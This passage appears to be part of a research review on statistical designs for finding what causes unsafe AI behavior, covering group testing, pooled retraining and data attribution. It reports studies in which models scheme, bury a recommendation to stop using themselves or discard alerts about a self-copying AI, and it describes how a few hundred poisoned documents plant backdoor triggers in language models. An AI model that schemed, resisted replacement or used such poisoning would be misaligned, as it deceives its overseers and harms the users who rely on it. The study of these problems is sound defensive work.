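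The best number of calls per trained model is the square root of

(cost of a training / cost of a call) × (sampling variance / seed variance)

where sampling variance is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*). If a training costs as much as 10,000 calls, this gives about 730 calls per model in the example. Any money left over should go to more trainings.

### Group tests that make mistakes

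In the simplest noisy version of group testing, each result is wrong with probability ρ, whether it should be positive or negative. Aldridge and colleagues show that each test can then provide at most 1 − *h*(ρ) bits of information, where

*h*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This limit applies to both adaptive and fixed designs. For three causes among 1,000 documents, dividing the counting bound of 27.3 bits by this figure gives a minimum of about 38 tests when 5% of results are wrong, 51 at 10% and 98 at 20%.

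Some methods lose much more than this. Binary splitting and Hwang's method never return to a branch they have discarded, so a single wrong result can ruin the search. If Hwang's method takes 29 tests with a 5% error rate, all 29 are right only 23% of the time. Running each test five times and using the majority result raises that chance to 97%, but requires 145 tests.

COMP handles false positives well, because a negative result still means the pool is clean. With 5% false positives and no false negatives, it needs 94 random pools instead of the 89 calculated earlier. False negatives are much worse, because a single one makes COMP rule out a real cause. With 89 pools and a 5% chance of missing the behavior, COMP would keep all three causes on its list only 7% of the time. But *Note on Noisy Group Testing* (2010) finds that for an ideal decoder, false negatives caused by dilution are in one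 sense easier to handle than false positives.

Noisy COMP judges each document by the share of its pools that test positive, rather than by any single result. If 3 of 1,000 documents are causes, each pool holds a quarter of the documents, and each result has a 5% chance of being flipped, then about 95% of a cause's pools test positive, compared with 57% of an innocent document's. The decoder classifies a document as a cause if its share is above a threshold between those two values. By a rough calculation, about 180 pools are enough to separate the three causes from the 997 innocent documents at least 95% of the time.

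Other decoders use the same results more efficiently:

- **Noisy DD** first removes documents that appear in many negative pools. It then looks for documents that are repeatedly the only suspect left in a positive pool.
- **Linear programming** looks for a short list of causes that explains the results. It may treat a result as wrong, but pays a penalty each time.
- **Belief propagation** gives each document a probability of being a cause and repeatedly updates these probabilities to fit the results of the pools.

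In simulations by Aldridge and colleagues with 10 causes among 500 items and 5% errors, belief propagation needed the fewest tests, and linear programming needed only slightly more. Noisy DD needed considerably more than either, and noisy COMP needed the most. Putting every item in nearly the same number of pools improved both belief propagation and linear programming.

Chen and Scarlett (2024) calculated how many tests two common random designs need in large problems, in *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing*. These limits assume a decoder that checks every possible set of causes, and no practical decoder has been proven to match them. Chen and Scarlett add that adaptive designs can use significantly fewer tests when causes are less rare.

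If causes make up a constant share of the *n* candidates, even testing each candidate once on its own is not enough. With a 5% error rate, 1,000 individual tests give about 50 wrong results, and the number of repeats per candidate needed to correct them all grows with the logarithm of *n*. *Noisy Linear Group Testing* (Hintze, Krieg and colleagues, 2024) proves that the total number of tests must grow as *n* ln *n*, even for adaptive designs.

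### When large pools hide a cause

Dilution can make false negatives more common as pools grow. One standard model gives every cause in a pool the same chance of having no effect, so a pool with several causes is more likely to test positive than a pool with one. Bui, Kojima and colleagues (2018) instead let the error rate depend on the total number of items in the pool (*Efficient Decoding Schemes for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing*). This better matches the concern that harmless text may weaken the influence of a bad training document.

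Whether pooling reduces the total number of conversations depends on how fast a cause's effect shrinks as the pool grows. The number of conversations needed to detect a small effect is proportional to one over the square of the effect. If a cause's effect is proportional to 1/√*s* in a pool of *s* candidates, each pool needs *s* times as many conversations, which cancels the *s*-fold reduction in the number of pools. If the effect is proportional to 1/*s*, pools of 100 need 100 times as many conversations in total as individual tests. Pooling may still be worthwhile for training documents, because it reduces the number of training runs.

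Before choosing a pool size, an investigator can measure dilution by planting a known cause, such as a document that teaches a particular bad response, in pools of different sizes.

### What *k* log *n* leaves out

When each run measures a rate and effects add, the Lasso can find a few causes among many candidates. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, proved that in large problems it needs about

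2*k* ln(*n* − *k*) + *k* + 1

runs to find *k* causes among *n* candidates. For three causes among 1,000 documents this is about 46 runs, and for three among a million it is about 87.

The exact formula applies when each candidate's setting is drawn independently from a normal distribution, whereas a document is either included or left out. Other kinds of settings can change the constant, and if two candidates nearly always appear together, the Lasso may pick the wrong one. The effects must also be large enough compared with the noise, a condition that does not appear in the formula.

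Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, derive a minimum number of runs for any decoder, and this minimum depends on the size of the smallest effect. Suppose each run includes a random half of the 1,000 documents and has a chance error of 1.7 percentage points, which is typical of 100 conversations at a 3% rate. Their minimum for finding three causes is then 22 runs if each cause adds 4 points, about 160 if each adds 1 point, and about 580 if each adds half a point. Halving a small effect roughly quadruples the minimum.

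The number of runs also depends on the share of candidates included in each run, *p*, because the variance of an estimated effect is proportional to 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. With the same noise per run, an experiment that includes each document 1% of the time needs about 25 times as many runs as one that includes it half the time. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) proves that the number of runs the Lasso needs can stay the same even when each run includes a tiny fraction of the candidates. But the related model of Wang and colleagues compensates by making each included candidate stronger, which an investigator cannot do with a document.

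### Rates and log-probabilities

Reducing a run to yes or no discards information. With 100 conversations per run, at least one unapproved email appears 63% of the time at a 1% rate and 99% of the time at a 5% rate, so "any unapproved email" is a poor test. Requiring at least three gives 8% false positives at the 1% rate and 12% false negatives at the 5% rate, which a noisy decoder can handle. Using the rate itself is better, because splitting the results into high and low at the median requires 57% more runs for the same precision when effects are small and the noise is roughly normal.

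A log-probability can do better still, because it removes sampling noise. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a particular sentence, estimating that chance to within about 10% takes a million sampled answers. The investigator can instead calculate it in a single forward pass from the probabilities the model gives each successive word. This covers only that exact sentence, though, and a model can usually express the same bad answer in many ways.

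*Signal and Noise* (2025) uses ordinary capability tests to measure how often a comparison of models partway through training agrees with the comparison at the end. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two comparisons agreed 92% of the time when models were scored by a measure based on the log-probability of the text, and 71% of the time when they were scored the usual way. On a set of medical questions, the figures were 87% and 61%. The log-probability measure did better on most of the tasks shown, but not all.

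### Very rare behavior

The number of conversations needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the behavior. Telling a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 5 in 10,000 takes about 59,000 conversations in a balanced design, and telling one in a million from five in a million takes about 5.9 million. Pooling lets all the candidates share these conversations, but it cannot reduce the number needed for a single comparison. With 560 conversations and a rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance of seeing no bad outcome.

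The investigator therefore has to make the behavior more common first, as Järviniemi and colleagues did by reworking their simulated work situations. For the office assistant, the investigator could choose tasks with an urgent deadline and a user who is slow to reply. The causes may differ under pressure, so the investigator should also check the final suspects in ordinary tasks, perhaps using log-probabilities.

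### A plan in four stages

With 3,240 conversations, slightly fewer than one-at-a-time testing needs, the investigator of the office assistant could proceed as follows:

| Stage | Settings | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare all on with all off | 2 | 560 |
| 2. Screen all eleven instructions | 24, the Plackett-Burman runs and their mirror images | 600 |
| 3. Separate the four leading suspects | 16, every combination of the four | 1,520 |
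| 4. Confirm on fresh samples | 2, the full prompt with and without the causes | 560 |

The first stage tests whether the instructions contribute to the misbehavior by comparing the assistant with all eleven on and all eleven off. If it misbehaves just as often with them off, the cause is probably elsewhere. If it behaves well in both settings, the misbehavior may be too rare to study, or one instruction may be inhibiting another.

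The second stage produces a shortlist, so it doesn't need a strict significance test. A single cause that adds 4 points would almost always be among the four largest effects. Two joint causes would both make the list only about half the time, because each has a main effect of 2 points and the chance error is over 1 point. An investigator who suspects joint causes should run more queries at this stage.

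The third stage tests all 16 combinations of the four suspects, with the other seven instructions off. This separates every interaction among the suspects, which the second stage could not do. It needs more conversations because an interaction is a difference between two differences. If a pair raises the rate from 1% to 5% only when both instructions are on, detecting the interaction takes about 380 conversations in each of the pair's four combinations.

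The last stage is necessary because picking the largest of many noisy estimates favors those that chance has inflated. In the second stage, the largest estimated effect among ten harmless candidates would typically be about 2.5 points. Fresh samples should include new scenarios as well as new conversations and, for training documents, new seeds.

### A staged screen of training settings

In *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, Chavarro Polania (2026) followed a similar sequence with small language models. The study measured error in predicting held-out text, so its 613 runs provide no direct evidence about unsafe behavior. The five factors were the model's depth and width, the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update), and the share of training spent lowering the learning rate.

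In the first screen, Chavarro Polania trained a model at each of 16 settings for 2, 5 and 10 minutes, always with the same seed. He then repeated the 5- and 10-minute screens with five seeds per setting. Four of the five factors still had clear effects after a correction for multiple tests, but the share of training spent lowering the learning rate did not. Its effect had been 0.045 in the 2-minute screen, but was 0.005 ± 0.014 at 5 minutes and −0.001 ± 0.004 at 10.

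Chavarro Polania concludes that the early signal did not replicate. But the repeats with new seeds did not include the 2-minute screen, and the other four effects also shrank as training got longer. The fifth factor may therefore have had a real effect that disappeared with more training.

The evidence is clearer that repeats with the same seed understate the noise. At the worst setting, two 10-minute repeats with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.0003. The interval reported for five different seeds implies a standard deviation of about 0.014, more than 40 times as large. In a separate 10-minute experiment that repeated runs without changing the seed, the fifth factor appeared to have a significant effect of −0.0028 ± 0.0013.

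The ranking also changed when settings were retested under other conditions. The best of the 16 settings at 10 minutes did worse than an intermediate width at 60 minutes, although the winning model was also larger. On a second computer with a different graphics processor, the best setting from the screen ranked last of the four tested.

Random search was a good way to find a strong setting. In three of five batches, 16 random draws matched or beat the best result of the original 10-minute screen. But random search did not identify the factors responsible, which an investigator looking for causes needs to know.

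### A screen that lost a third of its runs

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen ran into trouble with a larger design. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) examined systems that look up documents and use them to answer questions. The study measured the quality of the search results and whether the documents supported the answers, which stand in for misbehavior here. Eight factors with two to five options each gave 30,720 possible configurations. A computer search chose 242 that would allow estimates of all the main effects and two-factor interactions.

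Levy and colleagues completed 167 of the 242 planned runs. They dropped 63 because a small preliminary test showed that one option, an index of links between entities, doubled the response time without improving the results. Another 12 failed. With that option excluded, the completed runs estimated the main effects with 99.3% of the efficiency of the remaining plan. But the joint test of all 28 interactions required 232 estimates, more than the number of completed runs, so they could not run it as planned. The original design had only ten more runs than estimates, which left little room for losses.

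Because access to the model was limited, the search experiments also used only 93 queries per configuration, down from 2,300. If queries are independent, this makes the sampling error about five times as large.

A follow-up experiment tested the most promising interaction in the answer experiments, using all 20 combinations of the two factors with three seeds. The interaction was statistically significant but explained only 3% of the variation left after the main effects, compared with 20% in the broad screen. These percentages are not strictly comparable because they depend on how much noise each dataset contains.

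A simpler check did not require estimating individual interactions. The three changes that improved search results most when tested alone had a predicted combined gain of 47%, but a system that included all three improved by only 17%.

Using a second model to judge the answers also changed the scores, but not the ranking of the main systems. A third model's scores correlated at only 0.44 with the original judge's on 220 examples. Levy and colleagues therefore rely on comparisons between systems and treat the scores as approximate.

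## Can pooled retraining find the responsible training documents?

The usual way to screen training documents in pools is to train many *submodels*, each on a random subset of the documents, and measure the misbehavior in each one. A regression then estimates how much the misbehavior changes when each document is present. The subsets are random, so an investigator can reuse the same submodels to study a different misbehavior.

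### Shapley values and datamodels

In an early version, *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) sought to divide the income from a model among the people who had supplied its training data, such as hospital patients. It used the *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory. If documents join the training set one at a time in random order, a document's Shapley value is the average change in the model's performance when it joins. Calculating this exactly for *n* documents requires training on all 2ⁿ subsets.

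Jia and colleagues used an idea from group testing to estimate Shapley values with fewer trainings. Each run trains on a random subset of the documents, whose size is also drawn at random, with very small and very large sizes favored. For any two documents, the investigator adds up the performance in all runs that included the first but not the second, then subtracts the total for all runs that included the second but not the first. After scaling, this estimates the difference between their Shapley values, and every run contributes to many such comparisons. For *n* documents, the number of trainings grows as *n*(log *n*)², compared with *n*² log *n* for the standard method of sampling random orders, but it still exceeds the number of documents.

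*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) trained an image classifier 300,000 times, each time on a random half of CIFAR-10. ProxySPEX later reused these training runs. For each test image, a Lasso regression predicted how strongly a classifier would favor the right label, given which training images it had seen. With the best penalty on the number of causes, regressions fitted to 10,000 classifiers predicted more accurately than regressions fitted to all 300,000 without a penalty.

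Retraining confirmed that the regressions had found real causes. For each of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues used the regression to choose training images whose removal should lead to a wrong answer, then trained new classifiers without them. In over 90% of cases, the new classifiers got the test image wrong. For about half of the test images, removing about 250 training images or fewer was enough. But the design used six training runs per candidate, which was practical only because each run took 17 seconds.

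### The average marginal effect

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether submodels can pick out a few harmful items by planting such items in the training data. In one experiment, 50 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 carried a small red square, which taught the classifier to give a chosen wrong answer whenever the square appeared. This is a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when a trigger is present.

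Discarding up to half of the training images at random did not weaken the backdoor. It disappeared only in smaller subsets, so removing any one image from the full set has almost no effect. Lin and colleagues therefore measure each item's effect in subsets of many sizes. If *U*(*S*) is the response of a model trained on subset *S*, the *average marginal effect* of item *i* is

AME(*i*) = average of [*U*(*S* with *i*) − *U*(*S*)],

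taken over random subsets *S* that do not contain *i*. To draw a subset, the investigator first picks an inclusion probability *p* at random, such as 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and then includes each item with that probability. If *p* can take any value from 0 to 1 with equal chance, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value.

The size of the subsets matters. Suppose, for example, that the backdoor works whenever at least 10 of the 50 planted images are present. One planted image then makes a difference only when exactly nine of the other 49 are in the subset. That happens 14% of the time at *p* = 20%, about four times in a million at *p* = 50%, and never in the full set. Including each candidate in half of the runs gives the most precise estimates when effects add, but it would find nothing here.

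Lin and colleagues saw the same problem in an experiment on handwritten digits. Their method found 7.8% of the planted sources when they drew every subset at *p* = 50%, and 78.9% when they used a mixture of probabilities with the same number of submodels.

The regression has to account for the changing inclusion probabilities. In a run with inclusion probability *p*, an item's entry is 1/*p* if the item is present and −1/(1 − *p*) if it is absent, up to a constant factor. At *p* = 20%, the entries are 5 and −1.25, which average to zero because the item is present in one run out of five. With these entries, every value of *p* counts equally, and the effects of the other items cancel out on average. The coefficients are then proportional to the average marginal effects. If only *k* of the *n* items have an effect, the Lasso can estimate all the effects from a number of submodels proportional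 to *k* log *n*.

### Knockoffs

A Lasso fitted to noisy results will usually flag some harmless items. Lin and colleagues control this with *knockoffs*, which work much like the dummy factors in a Plackett-Burman design. They pair each real item with an imaginary one, which is marked present or absent in each run by a separate draw with the same probability. The imaginary item never enters the training data, so any effect the Lasso assigns to it is due to chance.

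An item's score is its own estimated effect minus its partner's, counting negative effects as zero. Scores well below zero show how large a difference chance can produce. In most of their experiments, Lin and colleagues used the strictest setting, which accepts an item only if its score exceeds the largest difference in favor of a partner.

In one version of the red-square experiment, the Lasso alone found 90% of the planted images, and 76% of the images it flagged were planted. With knockoffs, 97.5% of the flagged images were planted, and the share of planted images found fell only to 87%. For a simpler method, which compares average responses with and without each image, only 42% of the flagged images were planted at the same 90% detection rate.

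### What did the screens cost?

Lin and colleagues set the number of submodels at *c* × *k* × log₂ *n*, with *c* between 8 and 48. The table gives the resulting numbers for six of their experiments. Precision is the share of flagged items that were planted, and recall is the share of planted items that the method flagged.

| Candidates | Number | Planted | Submodels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
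| Images, retraining only the last layer | 4,960 | 10 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| Images | 49,970 | 20 | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| Images | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| Writers of handwritten digits | 3,578 | 10 | 1,890 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Web addresses that supplied images | 5,025 | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Groups of book reviewers | 1,000 | 11 | 2,630 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Pooling offers a modest saving over training once without each candidate. The first screen used a fifth as many trainings, the second a twentieth and the third a quarter, but the screen of book reviewers used 2.6 times as many. By the formula, pooling saves trainings only if the number of causes, *k*, is less than *n*/(*c* log₂ *n*). For 50,000 images and *c* = 16, the limit is 200 causes, or 0.4% of the data.

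These ratios understate the advantage of pooling, because removing candidates one at a time would probably have missed most of the causes. Lin and colleagues checked this for the 20-image backdoor by training 39 models, each with one image left out. Removing many of the planted images had nearly as little effect as removing harmless ones.

High precision with moderate recall is useful for diagnosis but may not be enough to repair the model. In the third experiment, an investigator who deleted only the flagged images would leave about 23 of the 50 planted ones, perhaps enough to keep the backdoor working. But anyone looking at the flagged images would see the red square and could search the rest of the data for it.

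The screens also linked each wrong answer to its own cause. Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors in one dataset, using 20 images for each, and ran the screen separately on wrong answers from each backdoor. At least 96% of the flagged images belonged to the right backdoor. A competing method that looks for unusual data grouped nearly all the planted images together.

*Warm-starting* makes each submodel faster to train. The investigator briefly continues training the full model on the subset, so that it forgets what the subset does not reinforce. For the 50-image backdoor, this cut the time per submodel from 108.5 seconds, when training from scratch, to 7.9 seconds. A screen with 18,700 warm-started submodels would take about 41 hours on one machine, compared with 377 hours for the 12,500 trained from scratch. The warm-started screen also had higher recall, at 87%.

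Warm-starting also adds noise. With 2,500 submodels, recall for the 20-image backdoor was 58.8% when training from scratch and 0.8% with warm-starting. Recall reached 64.8% with 15,000 warm-started submodels, which at the speeds above would still take less than half as long to train as 2,500 from scratch.

### Sources first, documents second

Three of the experiments in the table treat everything from one source as a single candidate. In one, the candidates are 5,025 web addresses, which supplied about 1.2 million images. An investigator who also wants to know which items within a source are responsible can use a hierarchical design.

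Lin and colleagues tried this on a million book reviews by 307,159 Amazon users. They sorted the users into 308 groups by the date of their first review and planted a trigger sentence in the reviews of 15 users, ten in one group and five in another. They trained each submodel on the reviews of randomly selected users within randomly selected groups. They then used one regression to look for the responsible groups and another, on the same submodels, to look for the responsible users within the flagged groups.

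With 1,588 submodels, the hierarchical design found about 60% of the planted users with almost no false alarms. The ordinary design, which treats all 307,159 users as separate candidates, found none with the same number of submodels. Testing each user alone would take 193 times as many training runs, a much larger reduction than in the screens of individual images. This reduction depends on the causes being concentrated in a few groups. If the 15 planted users had been in 15 different groups, the first regression would have had to find 15 groups, each with a weaker effect.

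### Doses of 250 documents

Language models can also need a minimum number of bad training documents before they learn to misbehave. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were too few to create this backdoor.

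The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Gibberish output is a stand-in for unsafe behavior, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

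This is partly good news for pooling. Large pools can hide a cause if harmless documents dilute its influence, but here more than 20 times as much clean text made little difference. An investigator might also screen the documents on a smaller model, since the same number of planted documents worked on the 600-million-parameter model and the largest one. Training the smaller model takes about 1/470 of the computation.

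No single planted document matters much. If there are 500, even removing half of them leaves enough to cause the misbehavior. Random pools have a related problem. If there are 250 planted documents, a random half of the training data will contain about 125 of them, and nearly always between 109 and 141. Unless the minimum number needed to cause the misbehavior is in that range, almost all the submodels will behave alike. Even if it is, adding one document changes the result in at most 5% of submodels.

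Varying the pool size helps, but screening individual documents would still take a very large number of trainings. By Lin and colleagues' formula with *c* = 8, finding 250 causes among a million documents takes about 40,000 trainings. If all 250 came from one of 1,000 websites, repeatedly halving the list would find that site in ten trainings. Pools should therefore keep together documents that are likely to share an origin, such as a website, an author or a contractor.

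An attacker could defeat grouping by website by spreading the documents over many sites. If five sites supplied 50 each, removing one site would leave 200 documents, which might still be enough to cause the misbehavior. This would then be a threshold group testing problem, with websites as the candidates. The investigator could also group documents by content, such as an unusual phrase they share, since every document in such an attack has to contain the trigger.

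### Gradients as a first filter

Most research on tracing behavior to training data tries to avoid retraining by using *gradients*, which show how training on an example would change a model's parameters. An *influence function* uses gradients to estimate how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. In the experiment with 20 planted images, Lin and colleagues found only two of them among the 190 with the highest influence scores.

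A newer method does far better on planted data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal activity, rather than its parameters, on the bad output and on each training example. The method records the activity at the end of the prompt and the gradient showing how that activity should change to begin the response, then ranks the training examples by their similarity to the bad output. The paper fine-tunes three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary and planted harmful examples. At least 98% of the 100 highest-ranked examples were planted, compared with 43% to 56% for the best older method. For backdoors, the new method scored at least 99.9% and the older ones at most 10%.

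The planted examples as a group caused the behavior. The backdoor never fired in models trained only on clean data, and it fired at least 99% of the time in models whose training data included the planted examples. But a ranking by similarity does not show how many of those examples were needed, or whether removing the top 100 would have stopped the behavior.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) did retrain models in *Concept Influence*, which studied emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Their method measures each example's influence on an internal direction that represents a concept, such as "evil", rather than on one particular output. Retraining Qwen2.5-7B without the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced its score for evil answers, while training only on those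 examples raised it. Results were broadly similar for Llama-3.1-8B and for sycophancy.

This is direct evidence about unsafe behavior, but it confirms a ranking rather than a short list of causes. Half of the examples in each dataset were bad, so there were many causes. A simpler filter, which measures how strongly each example activates the same direction, was 20 times faster than influence functions and about as good in many of the tests.

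An AI model can also read the data before training. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one model inspects a dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly training on it would push another model toward misbehavior. Removing the flagged examples from a real dataset usually made the trained models choose fewer bad answers on multiple-choice tests, but it made little difference in open-ended conversations.

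If the number of submodels grows as *k* log *n*, using such a filter to narrow a million documents to 1,000 only halves the number of trainings, and the screen can't find any cause that the filter missed. The filter's ranking may be more useful for choosing pools. The investigator could first retrain without the top-ranked 1% of documents. If the misbehavior stops, that pool contains at least one necessary cause, and a much smaller search can find it. If the misbehavior continues, the remaining documents are enough to produce it.

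### Differentiating through a whole training run

The most accurate gradient methods follow each example's effect through the entire training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backward through every training update to compute the exact rate at which the trained model's response changes with the weight of each training example. It predicts the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their rates.

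They tested the predictions by retraining on the data with a random 1% removed. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, predicted and actual results correlated at 0.97. Earlier methods did no better than chance. The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once, so for a single bad output it takes far less compute than training hundreds of submodels.

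But the calculation describes small changes to the full training set, and its predictions worsened as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data. It is in effect a noise-free way of removing documents one at a time, so it may miss the same documents that approach does. If a backdoor would survive the loss of half its documents, the calculated effect of removing any one of them could be close to zero.

Each output also needs its own calculation. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of calculations by pooling the outputs instead of the documents. One backward pass can measure each training example's effect on any weighted sum of outputs, and a few well-chosen sums are enough to estimate the effects on many separate outputs. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. An investigator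 who only wants to explain the average rate of misbehavior over 100 prompts needs one pass.

Long training runs are a harder problem. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers grew so large that 45% of the scores overflowed. After a correction, the scores' correlation with retraining results was only about 0.2, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model.

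Even accurate scores for individual blocks of text applied only to the training run that produced them. Rankings of the same blocks from runs with different random seeds had a correlation below 0.1. The patterns for whole families of data, such as worked examples or code, did recur across runs. If the same is true of misbehavior, a different document may be responsible in each training run, which is another reason to pool documents by source.

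### Retraining language models

Lee and colleagues also ran removal tests on whole families of data, using a model with 152 million parameters. They started from a point where the model had just begun to solve the test problems, continued training without one of the four families of arithmetic data, and repeated this with three seeds. When they instead removed the same amount of data at random, the model solved 148 of 200 problems. Removing worked examples reduced this to zero, and removing simple arithmetic facts reduced it to 126. Removing code or verbal explanations made little difference. Arithmetic is only a stand-in for misbehavior, but the experiment shows that 18 training runs can be enough to compare a few sources.

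Experiments on larger language models have used most parts of a pooled screen. Ilyas and Engstrom retrained Gemma-2B on random subsets, but only to check their predictions. Kowal and colleagues removed pools of suspect examples from the training data of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but they used a ranking to choose the pools. Souly and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters with pools of documents they had planted, so they already knew which documents were responsible. Lin and colleagues did use submodel screens to search for the causes, but their models were image classifiers and a small recurrent network for text.

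The usual objection is that retraining takes too much compute. Kowal and colleagues describe testing by repeated retraining as prohibitive even for small models. That is clearly right for pretraining a large model on thousands of subsets, but fine-tuning takes much less compute. If fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on a few thousand examples took ten minutes on one GPU, training 980 submodels would take about a week. If the examples came from 100 sources and two were responsible, Lin and colleagues' formula with *c* = 8 gives 106 submodels, which would take about 18 hours to train, plus the time to query each one.

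## Which parts of a prompt or scenario make unsafe behavior more likely?

Experiments on prompts can include far more runs than experiments on training documents. Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute collected 628,653 samples in the experiment on simulated work situations described earlier. Each sample placed one of 23 language models in one of 11 scenarios where it could do something people would disapprove of, and a second model judged whether it did. In one scenario, an assistant that ranks messages for a chief executive can bury a recommendation to stop using the assistant. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI that has copied itself elsewhere.

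The researchers varied 12 factors. They call the first six in the table strategic because a model with goals of its own would have reason to respond to them.

| Factor | What changed | Versions | Effect on unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal | 2 | Large increase |
| Goal conflict | Whether people in the scenario want something at odds with that goal | 2 | Large increase |
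| Threat | Whether the AI faces replacement or restriction | 3 | Increase, less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether a person will review the AI's actions | 2 | Seldom large, often inconsistent |
| Efficacy | Whether the action would achieve its aim | 2 | Small |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether people can read the AI's reasoning | 8 | Less consistent |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Whether the prompt forbids actions people would not want | 5 | Large decrease |
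| Independence instruction | Whether to act alone or consult people | 5 | Large, as instructed |
| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | 6 | Mostly as expected |
| Filler | How much unrelated material is present | 2 | Depends on the model's developer |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | 8 | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning tag | The label the AI puts around its reasoning | 8 | Very small |

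For each sample, the researchers chose a version of every factor independently at random. The versions form about 7.4 million combinations, so few settings occurred twice for the same model and scenario. They then fitted a logistic regression:

odds of an unsanctioned action = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)

The odds are the chance that the model takes the action divided by the chance that it does not. The starting level *b* depends on the model and the scenario, and each *c* is the contribution of one factor's current version. In this equation, changing one factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever versions the other factors take. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to 50%.

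### Goals matter more than consequences

Goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions not to take unwanted actions, and instructions about acting independently had the largest effects. To check consistency, Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 combinations of model and scenario. When goal instructions or goal conflict had a clear effect, they increased unsafe behavior in 92% of cases.

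Whether the action would work made little difference to how often the models took it. A model that misbehaved to bring about some result should act less often when the action would fail, so Järviniemi and colleagues take the finding as some evidence that the models respond more to prominent features of the story than to consequences. They add that the models may not have noticed the action would fail, since a scenario could describe a goal conflict over several paragraphs while the clue about failure might be a single calendar entry.

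Together, the strategic factors explained slightly more than half of what the regression could explain, and between 30% and 70% for most models. This share is a Shapley value, the measure applied earlier to training documents and here to the two groups of factors.

The effect of goals on the more capable models depends heavily on four scenarios where the right action is debatable. In one, a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned. Recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification first, which may be sensible. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out these four scenarios, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models. Most other effects stayed about the same.

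In many combinations of model and scenario, no factor's effect could be detected because the rate of unsanctioned actions stayed at or near 0% or 100%. GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in ten of the 11 scenarios (about 5,300 samples), while Llama 3.3 70B took the unsanctioned action in 7,107 of 7,118 samples of one scenario.

### Circular analysis

The researchers edited their scenarios until some unsanctioned actions appeared. This risks *circular analysis*, in which the way researchers select test cases produces the effect they then measure.

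Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a company plans to shut down an AI. The AI doesn't misbehave, so they edit the scenario until it does. They then delete the threat of shutdown, and the misbehavior becomes rarer. The threat may still have had nothing to do with the misbehavior. The researchers kept the edits that happened to work with the threat in place, so almost any later change could lower the rate.

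As a precaution, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each edit on randomly chosen models and on random settings of the factors, rather than on the setting most likely to produce unsafe behavior. They kept edits that raised the average rate. They had registered their research questions and planned analysis in advance, and they list the changes they later made.

The settings were not equally likely, which could still bias the results. Goal conflict was present in 75% of samples and a goal instruction in 89%, so the researchers mostly saw how their edits worked with those factors present. They acknowledge this risk but consider it minor. The precautions also don't make the scenarios more natural, and some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, often said that they might be in a test.

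A second experiment found an even larger effect of goals but was less protected against circular analysis. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues a goal that its users do not share. They ran 400 scenarios with and without a long-term goal, and with and without pressure, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement. With neither a goal nor pressure, the five models schemed in 22% to 32% of cases. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A goal alone raised the rate to 74% for OpenAI's o1 and 81% for Qwen3-8B, and adding pressure to the goal made little further difference.

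But Ruan and colleagues had first run every candidate scenario with a goal and a hint about how to pursue it, and kept only those in which at least one model schemed. Removing the goal from these scenarios should lower the scheming rate somewhat even if goals have no special influence. The selection did not use o1 or Qwen3-8B, so it cannot have favored those two models' quirks, but it could still have favored scenarios that elicit scheming best when a goal is present.

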